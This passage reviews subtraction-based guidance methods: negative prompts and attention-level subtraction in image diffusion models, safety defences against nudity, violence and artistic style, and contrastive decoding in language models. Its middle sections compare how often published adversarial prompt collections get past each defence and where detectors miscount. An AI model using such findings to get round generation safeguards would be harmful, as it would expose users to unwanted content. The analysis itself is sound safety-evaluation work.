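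Two methods get round this by subtracting inside the attention layers. For each patch of the image, such a layer compares a vector called a query with a key for every word of the prompt. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, then outputs the weighted average of another set of vectors, called values. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, compute this output once with the wanted prompt, giving Z⁺, and once with the negative prompt, giving Z⁻. They then apply three operations:

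1. **Extrapolate.** They compute Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻), which is the familiar guidance formula applied to the layer's output.
2. **Cap.** If the result is more than 2.5 times as large as Z⁺, they shrink it to that size.
3. **Blend.** They mix the result with the original Z⁺. For Flux models, the mix is one quarter new and three quarters original.

With the Flux settings, the final output can be at most 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 = 1.375 times as large as Z⁺, however large φ is. An earlier method, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ with no such limit, and Chen and colleagues found that it broke images on Flux-Schnell even at low strength. When they removed the cap and the blending from their own method, images deteriorated rapidly once φ exceeded 5.

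Guo and Du's method, Value Sign Flip, lets the subtraction vary across the image. It puts the words of both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values. If a patch gives a share W of its attention to the wanted words, the output is

W·Z⁺ − α(1 − W)·Z⁻

where α sets the strength. With α = 3, a patch that gives 95% of its attention to the wanted words gets 0.95Z⁺ − 0.15Z⁻, while one that splits its attention evenly gets 0.5Z⁺ − 1.5Z⁻. This resembles weighting by posterior odds, but the weight is separate for each patch, layer and step, and it comes from attention instead of an estimated probability. In a street scene with "umbrella" as the negative prompt, the attention to that word was strongest above people's heads, where the umbrellas would otherwise have appeared.

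Only the values change sign, while the keys stay the same so that the negative words still match the patches that resemble them. When Guo and Du reversed the whole text embedding, which also flips the keys, the negative prompt had almost no effect.

The methods were tested on 200 prompt pairs written by a language model, with two seeds per pair. The pairs are deliberately hard, since the negative prompt often names an essential part of the object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A vision-language model checked whether the object was present and the unwanted part absent, and rated image quality.

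| Method | Object present | Unwanted part absent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, default | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, retuned for removal | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.867 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28-step model | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
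| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |

Value Sign Flip removed the unwanted part most often, but even its strong setting left it in almost half the images. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 0.705 on the same prompts. Guo and Du also labelled a small sample of 20 images per method by hand. The labels confirmed Value Sign Flip's advantage in removal (0.55 for its quality setting against 0.25 for the retuned rival) but not in quality, where it scored 0.823 and Normalized Attention Guidance scored 0.895 at its default setting.

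### Better pictures and fewer unwanted things

The default version of Normalized Attention Guidance removes barely more unwanted content than using no negative prompt, yet Chen and colleagues report consistent improvements from it. On Flux-Schnell, FID fell from 25.47 to 24.46, and people preferred the images by a net margin of 34 percentage points for visual appeal. These benchmarks all used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they measure whether subtraction makes pictures better rather than whether it can keep a particular thing out. Chen and colleagues did have people judge images from prompt pairs such as "A photo of a pet" with "Cat" as the negative, and their method clearly beat NASA. But on Guo and Du's harder prompts, NASA removed more, according to the automatic judge.

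A negative prompt can improve an image without describing anything in it. Desai and Vasconcelos searched for good negative prompts by having the model generate an image as incompatible as possible with the user's prompt, then captioning that image. For a prompt describing a woman on a red carpet wearing a ring, the caption was "a white home with a garage and grass in the front yard". Using this caption as the negative prompt produced an image that followed the user's prompt better than the original image, which had distorted hands and rings. Desai and Vasconcelos later found that the best negative also changes during sampling (*Guiding Diffusion Models with Adaptive Negative Sampling Without External Resources*, 2025). For "photo of a dog", it changed from a living room to a cyclist, a baseball player, birds and finally badly drawn dogs.

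A safety method should leave the picture unchanged when the unwanted content is absent. Koulischer and colleagues tested this with unrelated negative prompts and counted any change as a fault. A quality benchmark gives higher scores for changes that make the picture look better, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

The best timing also differs. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to only the first quarter of the steps, they got nearly all of the improvement on Flux-Schnell, which uses four steps, and about 60% of the improvement in FID on SDXL, which was run with 25. Ban and colleagues found that subtraction worked best for removing objects in the middle steps. The two methods also subtract in different places, so the purpose of the prompt may not fully explain the difference.

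### Which models accept a negative prompt

Some current image models don't support negative prompts. FLUX.2 is one example, according to Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, updated in June 2026. The company advises users there and in its prompting guide to describe what they want instead, for example "empty street, deserted scene" rather than "no people".

Google's *Omit content using a negative prompt* lists the negative prompt as an optional field in requests to its Imagen models, but support depends on the model, according to Google's *FirebaseVertexAI Framework Reference*. Guo and Du tested a negative prompt on Qwen-Image, an open-weight model. The unwanted part was absent in only 19% of the images, compared with 10% when they wrote the negation into the main prompt.

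Rewording the prompt works when the user knows what should appear instead of the unwanted content, as with an empty street. It is harder to use as a general safety measure, because a service has no positive description of "anything except nudity" that it could add to every prompt without changing the pictures.

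## Safety tests on text-to-image models

To keep nudity or gore out of every picture, a service needs a defence that works whatever the user types. Most of the defences in this section subtract a fixed description of harmful content or a set of harmful examples. Researchers test them on ordinary users' prompts that tend to produce harmful images, and on adversarial prompts.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

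Schramowski and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. Their negative prompt n lists 20 unwanted things, from nudity and cruelty to theft and vandalism. With p as the user's prompt, the sampler follows

s(x) + g[s(x|p) − s(x) − μ(s(x|n) − s(x))]

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed 64 × 64 grid, not on pixels, and μ has a separate value for every number in that grid. To set it, the software subtracts the noise prediction for n from the one for p. Where this gap d is at or above a threshold, μ is zero. Elsewhere μ is S·|d|, capped at 1, where S is a strength setting. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and S·|d|, but the paper's account of the cap only fits the smaller.)

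The gate is meant to act only where the prompt steers the image towards something on the list, but it is crude. It uses the signed value of d, so a large negative gap opens it too. If gaps are negative about as often as positive, roughly half the grid passes regardless of the prompt. At S = 1,000, any gap larger than 0.001 gives μ = 1, so the gate is practically an on/off switch.

The method also has a warm-up period, which limits changes to the image by leaving the first steps uncorrected so that the composition can form. A momentum term strengthens later corrections by adding a running average of earlier ones, which helps with unwanted content that fills much of the picture.

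To build a benchmark, the group searched an online gallery for 26 keywords on seven themes and collected 4,703 prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion. They named the set I2P, for inappropriate image prompts. Perspective API rates only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would miss nearly all of them. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet found exposed genitalia or if Q16, a classifier for offensive images in general, flagged it.

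| Setting | Warm-up steps | S | Threshold | Images flagged | FID on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

At the Max setting, nearly everything passes the gate with μ = 1, so the formula becomes s(x) + g(s(x|p) − s(x|n)). This is almost the default negative-prompt formula, and Schramowski and colleagues note that the two often produce similar images. Max still halves the share of images flagged compared with negative prompting, perhaps because of the momentum term. The remaining 9% is close to the rate at which the two classifiers flag harmless images, so this test could not show much further improvement.

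For the prompt "japanese body", the Strong setting cut the share of nude images from over 75% to 12%. In a user study, 64% of judgements rated the Max image as at least as good as the original. The paper presents this as a slight preference for the safer images, but the 64% includes ties, so the only firm conclusion is that about 36% of judgements favoured the original.

Subtraction requires a model that has learned to represent the unwanted content, so the group advises against deleting all such content from the training data. Still, filtering and subtraction together worked better than filtering alone on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data.

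### Measuring the concept before removing it

*Concept Removal Guidance*, by Choi and colleagues, replaces the gate with an estimate of how much of the unwanted concept the emerging image contains. They define the presence of a concept c in an image x as log p(c|x). Up to a constant, this is log p(x|c) − log p(x), and earlier work had shown how to write such differences as averages of squared distances between noise predictions. Let e₀, e_p and e_n be the predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the negative prompt. The presence at one step is then proportional to

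|e_p − e₀|² − |e_p − e_n|²

This is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted prompt than to the one for the empty prompt. The full estimate combines the current step, multiplied by k/2, with a weighted average over the earlier steps. The current step is weighted heavily (k = 16 on Stable Diffusion 1.4) because it represents the predicted clean image.

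If the estimate is at or below a threshold τ, the sampler does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to e_p that brings the estimate down to τ. The squares of e_p cancel in the formula above, which leaves the estimate linear in e_p, and the smallest change has an exact solution:

e_p − w(e_n − e₀), with w = (presence − τ) / (k·|e_n − e₀|²)

In an invented example with τ = 0 and no earlier steps, the empty prediction e₀ is (0, 0), the unwanted prediction e_n is (3, 0) and e_p is (2, 1). The squared distance from e_p is 5 to e₀ and 2 to e_n. The correction moves e_p to (1.5, 1), which is equally far from both. In practice the group multiplies the correction by 1.8 because that blocks more attacks. Here that would move e_p to (1.1, 1), which is further than needed to make the distances equal.

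The direction is the same as in plain negative guidance, but the sampler stops steering near the threshold, so guidance doesn't affect images that already look nothing like nudity. The weight grows in proportion to the excess over the threshold, whereas posterior odds rise steeply as p(c|x) approaches 1. Nobody has worked out which distribution the procedure samples from, so the case for it rests on experiments.

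### Attack success on nudity

Choi and colleagues tested the defences on four published collections of adversarial prompts. Attack success is the share of images that NudeNet scores above 0.6. They computed CLIP score and FID on 1,000 harmless captions. ESD is a version of the model retrained to forget nudity.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell (three versions) | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
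|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.5–92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 16.8–21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 68.5–80.0% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| Dynamic guidance | 20.0–22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| ESD (retrained) | 2.1–5.3% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 31.39 | 53.39 |
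| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1–2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance has the lowest rate on every test except MMA-Diffusion, and it changes harmless pictures least. Some of the margins are tiny. The Ring-A-Bell rates are consistent with a set of 95 images, so 1.1% against ESD's 2.1% means one image against two. The P4D and UnlearnAtk results are more convincing.

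Safe Latent Diffusion does much worse here than a fixed negative prompt, the reverse of the result on I2P. The two formulas are nearly the same at the Max setting, so the wording is the first explanation I would check. The fixed negative prompt has seven terms for nudity and sex, while Safe Latent Diffusion's list covers 20 kinds of harm.

The comparison would also depend on which list of terms the baseline used. In Choi and colleagues' tests, SAFREE, a method that edits unsafe words out of the prompt's numerical encoding, let through 52.9% of P4D attacks with its original list and 42.3% with their list.

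They chose those terms partly by checking which ones scored highest on images from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the collections in the test. When the chatbot Grok wrote the list instead, attack success for Concept Removal Guidance rose from 2.6% to 5.3% on P4D and from 16.4% to 27.1% on MMA-Diffusion. With Grok's list as a fixed negative prompt, attack success was 33.1% on P4D and 42.3% on MMA-Diffusion. Concept Removal Guidance therefore kept most of its advantage over the fixed prompt on P4D, but much less of it on MMA-Diffusion.

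It is also unclear which formula the "fixed negative prompt" row represents. The paper defines the method as subtracting a separate term, which needs a third prediction at each step. But these runs took 3.20 seconds per image, the same as with no defence, while dynamic guidance and Concept Removal Guidance took about 4.8 seconds. The runs therefore probably used the default formula.

The threshold τ sets the trade-off between safety and fidelity. Lowering it from 30 to 0 cut attack success on MMA-Diffusion to 7.9% but raised FID to 52.05. The fixed negative prompt has about the same FID, but 45.3% of attacks succeed against it. Dynamic guidance can also reach 7.9% with different constants, at an FID of 57.25.

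On newer models the advantage shrinks:

| Model and method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no defence | 74.8% | 49.3% | 44.0% | – |
| SDXL, fixed negative prompt | 20.5% | 14.1% | 6.4% | 44.81 |
| SDXL, dynamic guidance | 14.6% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 50.34 |
| SDXL, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 44.77 |
| SD3, no defence | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | – |
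| SD3, fixed negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 35.83 |
| SD3, dynamic guidance | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% | 34.06 |
| SD3, Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 35.46 |

The sampler still has the lowest or tied-lowest attack success rate, but its FID is no better than that of a fixed negative prompt. On SD3, τ is set to zero, so the sampler intervenes as soon as the estimate turns positive, which may explain why it loses its FID advantage there. The attacks are also weaker on these two models. MMA-Diffusion succeeds on fewer than half of attempts against them, compared with 95% against an undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4.

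Thirty participants judged artistic style by looking at 100 images per method and choosing among five painters. Without a defence, they recognised Van Gogh's style in 83.7% of the images meant to have it. A fixed negative prompt lowered this to 37.6%, dynamic guidance to 30.4% and Concept Removal Guidance to 25.9%, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing. For the other four painters, accuracy stayed at about 82% with Concept Removal Guidance but fell from 80.3% to 72.4% with dynamic guidance, so dynamic guidance also damaged styles it was not meant to remove.

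### Why violence is harder to remove

Choi and colleagues repeated the Ring-A-Bell test for violence, with "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" as the negative prompt. Without a defence, 96% to 99% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 63% to 76% with a fixed negative prompt, 35% to 40% with dynamic guidance, and 25% to 30% with Concept Removal Guidance.

Part of the gap between nudity and violence may come from the detectors. The nudity tests used NudeNet and the violence tests used Q16, which Schramowski and colleagues warn tends to flag images even when most of the offending content is gone. But the gap also appears when both categories are tested with the same procedure. On I2P, the Max setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of images flagged by 83% for sexual prompts (from 35% to 6%) and by 67% for violent ones (from 43% to 14%).

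A more likely reason is that violence takes more forms than nudity. Nudity looks much the same across pictures, whereas a violent picture may show a wound, a weapon, a beating or a burning house, and five words cover only some of these. Guidance does little to remove content that its description omits. With only the nudity terms, Concept Removal Guidance let through 87% to 91% of the violent attacks. Violence can also depend on how the things in a picture relate to one another, as with a knife that is harmless in a kitchen but not in a fight.

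*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tests this explanation by comparing its method, which divides each harm into sub-concepts such as blood and weapons, with a version that averages them into one. On 60 prompts per category, dividing the harms raised the share of safe images from 46.7% to 58.3% for self-harm and from 36.7% to 46.7% for illegal activity. For violence, the share rose from 85.0% to 88.3%, a difference of only two prompts. It stayed at 98.3% for sexual content, where there was hardly any room to improve. The broad pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence on violence itself is limited.

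### Steering away from example images

A picture can be harmful in ways that a short list of words doesn't capture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, describe the unwanted content with a set of images instead. Let D(x) be the average clean image that could lie behind the noisy image x, and D_unsafe(x) the same average over unsafe images only. They prove that the average over safe images is

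D_safe(x) = D(x) + β(x)·(D(x) − D_unsafe(x))

where β(x) is the posterior odds that x comes from an unsafe image. With exact quantities, the method, called Safe Denoiser, therefore samples the complement target at λ = 1.

The practical version is less exact. It estimates D_unsafe as a weighted average of the example images, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced x after noise was added. Computing the denominator of β would require a pass over all the billions of safe training images, so the practical version keeps only the numerator and multiplies it by a tuned constant. It also stops correcting after the early steps, because later corrections based on an average of a few hundred photographs would disturb the fine detail.

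To block nudity, the group used 515 example images, which add only 0.02 seconds per picture. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which never explicitly mention nudity, Safe Denoiser alone cut attack success from 96.2% to 63.3%. Its advantage over text-based methods is clearest on these prompts. To test style removal, the group asked Stable Diffusion for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, and it imitated Munch's *The Scream* although the prompt never names it. Using four versions of the painting as examples to avoid removed the style but kept Barbie in the picture.

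The results are more mixed for other harms. On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven categories, adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.153 to 0.144. But the probability rose from 0.144 to 0.161 for illegal activity and from 0.150 to 0.159 for shocking content.

In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) put several example-based methods into one framework that pushes generated images away from the unsafe set according to the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples based on the similarities between their members. They use control-barrier functions, a tool from robotics for keeping a robot clear of obstacles, to argue that guidance must be strong in a critical early window and should then fade to zero.

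The original settings apply the guidance only during the first 20% of sampling, a window that contains no steps in a four-step generator. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) tried a narrow window on such a model, found that the images hardly changed, and had to apply the guidance throughout sampling.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) takes the steering signal from outside the generator. At each step, CLIP compares the predicted clean image with a description of the harm. If the similarity passes a threshold, the sampler moves the image in the direction that lowers it. An outside body could then decide what counts as harmful, without relying on what the generator has learned.

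### Separating the decisions

Most of these methods use a single unsafe description to define the harm, detect it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) argues that this fails when a picture mixes harmful and harmless content. Its method adds a controller to an existing defence. At each step, the controller chooses a full correction, a correction without some of the part that would weaken the user's prompt (similar to Perp-Neg), or no extra correction. The choice depends on how well each correction aligns with the evidence of harm and with the prompt. The extra correction fades over the last 28% of the steps.

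The next table combines its results with those for Safe Denoiser, which used the same collections and the same NudeNet threshold. Here FID compares the outputs with real photographs.

| Defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 |
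| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| with Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 |

Decoupled Safety Control has the lowest attack success in every column, and it needs no example images. Switching off any one of its five stages raised attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%. On SD3, Decoupled Safety Control lowered SAFREE's rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

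The November paper on example-based spatial guidance objects to the single negative concept itself, arguing that a direction that averages nakedness, sexual acts and suggestive poses is too blurred to remove any of them precisely. Its method uses a pack of sub-concepts, each with harmful keywords, example images and a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". The sampler intervenes only once the prompt's direction lines up with the broad concept. It then uses the network's attention maps to find where each sub-concept appears, and in those places adds a multiple of

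e(safe counterpart) − e(harmful sub-concept)

where e is the noise prediction for each. This follows the old rule that a negated concept needs a positive one beside it. Static is about equally unlike a clothed person and a naked one, so the formula has much less reason to favour it than plain subtraction does.

The paper replaces the yes-or-no detector with Qwen3-VL, a model that can interpret images. It labels each image as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. The last label is for images that have collapsed or lost their subject. People chose the same label as Qwen3-VL 82.6% of the time overall, with 93% agreement on sexual content and 70% on harassment.

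The extra "not relevant" label identifies images that a detector would count as safe but that don't match the prompt. RECE, a method that edits the model's weights, produced no fully unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell, but 45.6% of its images were not relevant. That figure was 11.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting and 1.3% for the new method. On I2P, an average of 73.6% of the new method's images were safe or partly unsafe across the seven categories, compared with 54.5% for SAFREE and 35.0% for no defence. The new method still failed on more than half of the prompts about illegal activity.

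### How far the measurements can be trusted

*Decoupled Safety Control* provides the most direct check on the detectors. Five doctoral students labelled all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion images for each defence without knowing which method had made which image, and four automatic judges rated the same images. The table gives the share that each judged unsafe.

| Judge | Safe Latent Diffusion with Safety-Guided Flow | Safe Latent Diffusion with Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control |
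|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

Decoupled Safety Control did best under every judge, so the ranking looks reliable, but the rates do not. NudeNet missed about a third of what people considered unsafe in the first column, and two of the newer detectors gave about half the human rate in the last column. On CoPro, adding the controller to SAFREE lowered the average score by 42% according to the original classifier, but by only 18% according to people.

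When Qwen3-VL classifies the images with its four labels, the example-based methods lose most of their advantage. Judged by NudeNet, Safe Denoiser lowers SAFREE's failure rate on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1% to 46.9%, and Safety-Guided Flow lowers it to 42.3%. In the November paper, which used Qwen3-VL, the share of fully unsafe images was 20.2% for SAFREE alone, 23.7% with Safe Denoiser and 18.6% with Safety-Guided Flow. The four-label rubric is lenient because it counts partly unsafe images as successes, and the runs may have differed in other ways. The NudeNet figures are also partly circular, because NudeNet was used, at the same cut-off of 0.6, both to select Safe Denoiser's example images and to judge its results.

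FID also needs careful reading, because it depends on the reference images. Choi and colleagues compare each method's images with those of the undefended model. This is a reasonable test of how much a defence changes harmless images, but it doesn't measure their quality. A defence that never switched on would score perfectly, and one that improved the images would score worse. When the reference is real photographs, as in the tests of Safe Denoiser and Decoupled Safety Control, a defence can score better than no defence. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method makes the images more varied, but concede that such small gains may not be visible. FID scores also can't be compared between papers. Safe Latent Diffusion at Max has an FID of 18.76 in its own paper and 62.59 in Choi and colleagues' tests.

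The largest gap in these results is that they show little about attackers who can study a defence and keep trying. Nearly all the results come from fixed, published lists of prompts, most of them older than the defences, so a low rate mainly shows that a defence stops known attacks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompts may still get past their method, and recommend it as one layer of protection among several.

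## Subtracting token probabilities in language models

In a language model, plain subtraction gives each possible next token the score

(1 + λ) log p − λ log q

where p is the base model's probability and q is the dispreferred model's. The software can always turn these scores into probabilities, because the vocabulary is finite and a language model's last step gives every token a probability above zero. At any λ the result is a valid distribution over the next token, whereas the quotient of two Gaussians may not exist at all.

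A valid distribution can still favour nonsense. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the last is junk that makes no sense in context:

| Token | Base | Dispreferred | Base ÷ dispreferred | Base × that ratio | Same, with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5 | 0.9 | under 0.1% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Harmless | about 0.5 | about 0.1 | under 0.1% | 86.9% | 90% |
| Junk | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 | over 99.9% | 3.5% | 0% |

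The last three columns show the chance of drawing each token. Dividing the base probability by the dispreferred one gives the junk token nearly all the probability, because its probability is 10,000 times lower under the dispreferred model than under the base model. Multiplying the base probability by that ratio is plain subtraction at λ = 1. The harmless token is now the most likely, but the junk token still has a 3.5% chance, about 3,500 times its chance under the base model. If every step had these probabilities, 97% of 100-token texts would contain junk. At λ = 2, the junk token's chance rises to 98.8%.

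The method in the last column first removes every token whose base probability is below a tenth of the top token's, here 0.05. The complement target doesn't need such a rule. If a tenth of the base model's outputs are unwanted at this point, the complement target multiplies the three base probabilities by 0.82, 0.98 and 0.99999, so the junk token stays at about 0.001%.

### Contrastive decoding and the cutoff

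The cutoff comes from contrastive decoding, which would have selected "NetMessage" without it. Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. In their main tests, the expert was OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and the amateur was OPT-125M, with 125 million. The method keeps the tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the expert's most likely token, then scores each one by log p − log q. It searches for a high-scoring text instead of sampling, keeping the five best partial texts at each step.

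The threshold rises with the expert's confidence. If the top token has a probability of 5%, any token above 0.5% stays in, but if it has a probability of 99%, no other token can pass. This corrects the ratio's second fault, its low scores for tokens that are obviously right. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad endings score higher. The cutoff removes those endings and leaves only "orn".

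Li and colleagues tested the cutoff by removing it, using GPT-2 XL as the expert. Perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. Coherence, measured as the similarity between sentence embeddings of the prompt and its continuation, fell from 0.69 to 0.23. Diversity, which measures how rarely short word sequences repeat, rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0 because incoherent text seldom repeats them.

The method did well with the cutoff in place. The next table shows diversity and then coherence for OPT-13B, which continued 32-word openings for 256 tokens. Nucleus sampling, the usual method for open-ended text, draws from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

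| Method | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 0.08, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.63 | 0.02, 0.51 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92, 0.62 | 0.92, 0.55 | 0.93, 0.48 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.94, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.69 | 0.89, 0.62 |

Human judges preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

The cutoff suits this purpose better than it suits safety. Li and colleagues rely on the expert being less sure of the bad continuation than the amateur is, so that better tokens pass the cutoff and can replace it. An attacker looks for prompts where that fails. If the base model gives a harmful token a probability above about 91%, the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so only the harmful token passes and subtraction has no effect at any strength.

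The cutoff also applies to each token separately. Each chosen token can be up to ten times less probable than the most probable option at that step, so over 20 tokens the gap can compound to a factor of 10²⁰.

### Why a weaker model is worth subtracting

Li and colleagues used the pure ratio, which depends heavily on the cutoff. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, returned to (1 + λ) log p − λ log q and kept the cutoff. They subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at λ = 0.25 and 56.8% at λ = 0.5, then fell to 44.6% at λ = 1. When the model took a majority vote over many sampled answers, the cutoff alone gave no gain, so the subtraction seems to be responsible for the improvement in that setting.

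But subtraction lowered accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. It also slightly reduced performance on plain arithmetic, and it didn't improve results on problems far beyond the large model's ability.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a theory that accounts for much of this. Suppose that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The amateur and the expert are two points on that line, and subtracting one from the other extends it. The result equals the logits of a hypothetical larger model whose size is

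expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^λ

For the LLaMA pair, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters and λ = 1 to one with 2.8 trillion. Linear extrapolation is less likely to hold over the longer distance, which would fit the drop in accuracy at λ = 1.

The theory also predicts a fault that Chang, Peng and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but only the larger model gives "Invertebrates" a noticeable probability. The trend for "Invertebrates" is therefore steeper, and extending both trends ranks it above "Bees". A cutoff helps only partly, because a threshold high enough to exclude "Invertebrates" would also exclude many good tokens. This fault may partly explain the loss in factual recall.

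On this account, the small model is useful because it indicates the direction of improvement, much as in autoguidance for images. *Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (2024) gets its weaker model by switching off random parts of the large one, the same kind of damage Karras and colleagues used, and reports better reasoning without a second network. O'Brien and Lewis found that subtracting a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, while subtracting a version saved a tenth of the way through training raised it to 57.0%.

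They also tried a textual negative prompt, subtracting the predictions the large model made when its prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers. This raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%. The wrong examples hadn't made the model bad enough, since it still solved 41.3% of the problems even with these examples.

Both contrastive decoding papers test quality, and neither measures harmful output. The theory gives little reason to expect the benefit to carry over, because a toxic model isn't an earlier point on a line that leads to better models. Chang, Peng and colleagues warn that when the two models have different training data, subtraction reverses whatever bias the amateur has. This is useful for reducing toxicity, but it applies equally to every other difference between the two models.

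The method remains in use. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, covers its reasoning gains and several methods derived from it, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) presents O'Brien and Lewis's formula and cutoff unchanged. But safety work sometimes omits the cutoff. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the logits of an "uncensored" Qwen2.5-7B, given an unsafe system prompt, from those of the ordinary chat version. Their formula, log p − α log q, has no cutoff and no extra weight on log p, the base model's term. As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score on responses that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

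The algebra of their formula may explain the collapse. For α below 1, the formula is plain subtraction at λ = α/(1 − α), followed by multiplying all the logits by 1 − α. At α = 0.75, this means λ = 3 and logits a quarter of their normal size, which flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more probable. At α = 1, the formula is the pure ratio, which gave the junk token over 99.9% in the example above. The collapse therefore seems to be due more to this formula than to subtraction in general.

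### Language model arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derive formulas of this kind from a single principle. They write M for the base model and M_toxic for the same model conditioned on toxicity, and look for the distribution P that minimises

D(P, M) − a·D(P, M_toxic)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log P − log M over tokens drawn from P, which is zero when the two distributions match. P should therefore be close to M and far from M_toxic. Collecting terms gives the solution

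log P = (log M − a·log M_toxic) / (1 − a) + constant

This is plain subtraction with λ = a/(1 − a), so a has the same role as α in the Gaussian case. Dekoninck and colleagues use a weight of 0.6 for their baseline, which corresponds to λ = 1.5. Their theorem requires the weights to have a positive sum, which here means a < 1. If the sum is negative, the problem becomes maximising a divergence, and nothing keeps the solution close to the base model.

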